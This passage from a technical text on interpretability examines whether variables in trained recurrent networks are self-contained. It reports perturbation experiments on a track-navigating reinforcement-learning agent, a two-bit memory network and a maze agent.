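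If $Y$ also fails for swapped states, it depends on detail that varies in normal operation, and the objection does not apply. If $Y$ fails only for artificial pushes, the critic is right about the recorded conditions, and the analyst can fairly claim that $Y$ is self-contained under those conditions. But the dependence is still part of the network, and new inputs, added noise or damage could make it affect $Y$, so the claim may not hold more generally.

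### Perturbing a trained agent

This happened in an agent that Hawes and Nolan (2026) studied in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. The agent had a plain recurrent network of 512 units and learned by reinforcement to stop in a reward zone on a virtual track. On half the trials the zone was unmarked, so the agent had to work out its own location from its speed, which varied randomly. The first two principal components of the network's activity traced a loop that represented location.

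At every step, the researchers converted the activity to principal components, fixed some of them at chosen values and converted the result back. The altered activity determined both the agent's action and its next hidden state. When they fixed the first two components at values for a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they used values for the reward zone, it stopped everywhere on the track.

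Fixing the smaller components at their averages showed how much the rest mattered:

| Components left free | Result |
|---|---|
| First 4 | Agent still tracks location, but earns less reward |
| First 15 | Over 99% of rewards at the training speeds |
| More than 35 | Needed for over 99% at new speeds |
| All except the 6th | Performance on unmarked trials falls by 93% |

Principal components are orthogonal, so fixing the sixth at every step does not directly change the first two. Fixing it ruined the behaviour but hardly affected how well location could be decoded. Fixing the fourth did impair decoding, which suggests that the location variable depends on that component, unless the decoder used it directly. The activity stayed among its usual states when the researchers fixed the sixth component, but multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 drove it far from them.

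A further experiment gives clearer evidence that location is not self-contained. Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent weights into 512 patterns by singular value decomposition, and the two strongest largely generated the location signal. A sudden change of speed made that signal slightly wrong, and the full network corrected it one step later. The error remained when only the two strongest patterns were kept for that step. Cutting the inputs from the weaker patterns to either of the two strongest reduced reward on unmarked trials at half speed to zero. A few components describe location well, but keeping the location signal accurate requires many weak signals from the rest of the network.

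These changes to the weights alter the rule itself, so they are not pushes in the sense used here. The component experiments also ran in the live task, where the agent's altered stops changed its later observations. Most of the detailed figures come from one agent, but fixing components had similar effects across 92 trained networks.

The stored state in Dinc and colleagues' two-bit network passed an intervention test because it survived disturbances to 100 added units. The added units had random connections to the original ones, so missing connections cannot explain why the state survived. A 5-millisecond pulse to the original units switched the state, but pulses to the added units over 100 milliseconds did not.

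Li and colleagues went further and randomised most dimensions of a hidden state. Their maze agent normally needed about 250 steps to settle on a route, but only about 50 when it started with a hidden state from a run that had already settled in the same maze. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the dimensions most correlated with the shape of the agent's path and replaced the others with random values. Randomising only the path-related dimensions brought the time back to about 250 steps.

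The agent could therefore find its route using the path-related dimensions, without the particular values of the others. The experiment measured only how quickly the agent settled, so it does not establish that the path-related dimensions evolve independently of the others. To test this, one could run the agent from the original and randomised hidden states on the same observations and compare the path-related dimensions at each step.
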